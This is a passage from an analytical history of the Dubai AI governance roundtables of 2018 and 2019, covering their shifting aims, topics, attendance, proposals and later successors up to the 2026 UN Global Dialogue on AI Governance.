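The organisers recommended five subjects for further study. Education covered training policymakers and citizens in the risks of AI, teaching people new skills and redesigning school systems. Trust concerned how to build confidence in AI in fields such as medicine, law and finance. Privacy concerned how to give vital services access to data while protecting the people it described. Competence involved ensuring that people using AI had the right abilities, and bias concerned how to measure, prevent and correct unfair results from algorithms.

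These are large gaps for a document that was supposed to lead to a roadmap. A roadmap would set out what a government should do, in what order and preferably by when, and the extract does none of this. It also recommends data exchanges while listing the balance between privacy and access as unsolved, although a government would need to settle that balance before designing an exchange. The organisers described the 2018 meeting as a way to gather information and take inventory of existing and proposed policies. One day was enough for that, but they had promised much more.

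The Future Society gave a grander account in *Maturing efficient processes for global governance of AI* (2018), a proposal for a panel at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. It said the roundtable had produced a "highly visible and actionable report and action plan", which had gone to the UAE's AI minister. The action plan may have been a separate, private document containing the missing steps. But the think tank was trying to win a place on the conference programme, and the organisers were probably not satisfied with the plan, since their briefing pack for 2019 gave the aim of creating "more implementable and practical solutions" than the first meeting had.

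The proposal also says that the minister "commissioned" the roundtable and that The Future Society led its organisation. This makes a paid contract somewhat more likely but doesn't prove there was one.

### Three objectives for 2019

In February 2018 the organisers had wanted policy recommendations and a roadmap for nations to adopt. The briefing pack for 2019 has three objectives instead:

1. Gather information about AI technologies, their social and economic impact, and governance policies around the world.
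2. Turn it into a governance framework, policy options and practical guidelines for use by the UAE, "as a pioneer", and by other governments.
3. Serve as the world's authoritative forum for dialogue on AI governance and for developing policies on it.

The first objective is more modest than the aims of 2018. According to the pack, AI research and adoption are uneven around the world and governments are experimenting with different responses, which is a good reason to find out what they are doing before advising them. The second objective still includes the hope of influencing other countries, but it names the UAE as the framework's first user, so only the host government needed to adopt it. The pack still uses the word "roadmap", but only as the heading of a timetable for preparing the next meeting.

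The third objective is bolder than anything the organisers had said a year earlier. According to the pack, it required an annual meeting and a "continuous, broad, and inclusive dialogue". It also required others to treat the forum as authoritative, which the organisers could not control.

The roundtable had a strong competitor in the OECD, whose expert group on AI met at the same hotel just before it, on 8 and 9 February 2019. The group reviewed and broadly approved its draft principles for trustworthy AI. Juárez Mojica helped lead the subgroup defining AI. The draft was due to go to the OECD's governing council, and the member countries adopted a set of AI principles that May, whereas the roundtable had no members who could adopt anything.

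Not everyone involved had adopted the new aims. The University of Cambridge Faculty of English's *Dr Sarah Dillon to Chair Expert Group on Narratives of Artificial Intelligence* announced that the second meeting would produce "dynamic policy recommendations" and an "aligned Global Strategy", which is close to the language of 2018. It still called the event the Global A.I. Governance Forum.

### Fourteen topics and 250 people

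The organisers tried to get more practical results by starting earlier. From October 2018 their team drafted background papers on the main topics, so that the experts would arrive with some shared knowledge. Between November and January they planned two rounds of calls on each topic. The first was to improve the papers and identify the most pressing issues, and the second to prepare for the day itself. There were fourteen topics in four groups, and each participant picked one from every group:

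- the state of AI: current technology and its likely path, geopolitics, "agile" governance, and AI whose decisions people can interpret and explain
- governing AI in different settings: the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks; governments' capability for "smart" governance; adoption in developing countries; and AI in the courts and legal practice
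- shared benefits: a commons for data and AI, international cooperation on governance, and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals
- economy and society: safety and cybersecurity, economic and social impact, and public trust and the stories people tell about AI

The new topics followed the 2018 recommendations only loosely. Trust had its own topic, and competence was close to "smart" governance. Education, privacy and bias did not appear in the titles, although education was discussed on the day.

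About 250 people attended in 2019, according to the World Government Summit's *Governance of A.I. Roundtable*, up from roughly 100 in 2018. The Future Society had raised its count for 2018 from "almost 100" to "over 100" by the time of its proposal to the Internet Governance Forum. The 2019 meeting was also divided into many more parts. Emerj (2019), an AI research and media company whose chief executive, Daniel Faggella, took part, described dozens of tables across three or four sessions of about an hour each. Because the sessions were short, much depended on the papers and calls beforehand.

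Some of the tables produced specific ideas. Juárez Mojica sat at one that discussed who should pay for the air traffic control, landing sites and new regulator that civilian drones would need. He suggested that drone operators could pay for flight licences, much as telephone companies pay for radio frequencies. At a table on the use of AI in government, he proposed using smart cameras to improve security in Mexican cities. This was practical, but it raises the privacy question that the 2018 report had left open.

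Havrda, who worked for the AI company GoodAI, chaired a subcommittee on gradual economic and social change. Its members discussed requiring a human being in some personal services, and a "tax on attention", which companies would pay according to how much of users' time they took up. The argument was that people's time online is limited, and the tax would give companies a reason to offer more value for each minute of it. Another idea was to let companies deduct an investment from their taxes immediately if they had a clear plan for their staff.

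There was also a session on AGI, chaired by Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. Faggella thought the subject was still far from the centre of AI policy but was slowly reaching policy experts. Havrda left convinced that the world needed an agreement on how to distribute the benefits of AGI and a "CERN for AI", a reference to the physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund together. He also thought experts understood the immediate and existential risks of AI fairly well but had neglected the risks in between.

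These proposals are more definite than those Futurism reported in 2018, so the preparation may have helped. But they came from individual participants and tables, and neither Havrda nor Juárez Mojica reported that the whole meeting had endorsed them. The World Government Summit said the roundtable's main product, a "multilayered AI governance framework", was still in development. The framework was to have "international legitimacy", but the summit did not explain who would confer it, one of the questions left unanswered the year before.

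Data sharing is the only subject with documented follow-up after the meeting. Emirates 24/7's *UAE leads data sharing platform to deploy AI* (2019) reported that a session on a "Global Data Commons" had worked on a platform for using the world's data to address its most pressing problems. Banifatemi's *Background on AI and Data Commons* later listed a Dubai roundtable on AI and data sharing first in a timeline for AI Commons, a project to make AI tools and knowledge available to anyone. Workshops in Montreal and Paris followed that year. The timeline gives only the order of events, so the workshops might have happened without the Dubai roundtable.

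### After 2019

The roundtable does not seem to have met again under this name. Hodes's biography and The Future Society's profile on Idealist both mention only two years of meetings, so the plan to meet every year had apparently failed by 2020.

The summit's calendar partly explains the roundtable's absence. In June 2019 Sheikh Mohammed moved the next edition to November 2020 to coincide with Expo 2020, the world's fair in Dubai. Gulf Today's *100000 participants to grace* (2019) reported that the organisers expected more than 100,000 people. Then the pandemic came, and Dubai Media Office's *World Expo governing body's Member States vote in favour of Expo 2020* records the decision to postpone the fair by a year. The World Governments Summit held some sessions in March 2021, but its list of past summits shows the next full edition in 2022. The roundtable therefore had no ordinary summit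 to join for three years. This doesn't explain why it did not return once the summit resumed, and the organisers gave no public reason.

Al Olama hosted another AI roundtable at the summit, "Towards a Future of Responsible AI", on 14 February 2024. It was scheduled for two and a half hours. The delegates included ministers from Egypt, Colombia and Mauritania, a senior American official, and the heads of the chip maker Nvidia and the data company Palantir. The resulting white paper, the UAE Government's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (2025), calls for a global ethical code, open-source AI, and rules on how people use AI rather than on what goes into building it. The delegates reasoned that laws about inputs would be hard to apply because nobody could yet trace a language model's answer back to particular data.

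The white paper lists several precedents, including European data protection law, the EU's AI Act and Al Olama's appointment in 2017, but not the roundtables of 2018 and 2019. If those meetings had produced a framework that the UAE was using, this list would have been an obvious place to mention it. The delegates also returned to earlier topics, including trust, biased training data and the need to educate judges and regulators, and noted that about 160 sets of ethical guidelines for AI already existed. They thought any global governance should ideally be based on a body such as the UN, with the UAE as an ideal convener.

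The Future Society's own series has lasted longer. Its seventh Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, held in London on 4 December 2025, had 140 participants and the OECD and UNESCO as partners. According to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), participants discussed common systems for reporting AI incidents and "red lines", meaning internationally enforceable limits on unacceptable risks such as AI-enabled biological weapons. The 2018 participants had reportedly agreed that governments could not ban AI research. Red lines need not ban research, but they assume that prohibitions can work. The 2026 report also recommends strengthening existing international forums over relying mainly on new institutions, which is nearly the opposite of trying to establish a new forum as the world's authority.

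The UN now has the best claim to that position. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, reports over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. By either count it was far larger than the Dubai meetings, and every government could take part, but it ended in a summary by its two chairs rather than binding rules. The United Nations (2026) traces the Dialogue to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among its member states, and to a General Assembly resolution. The next one is due in New York in May 2027.
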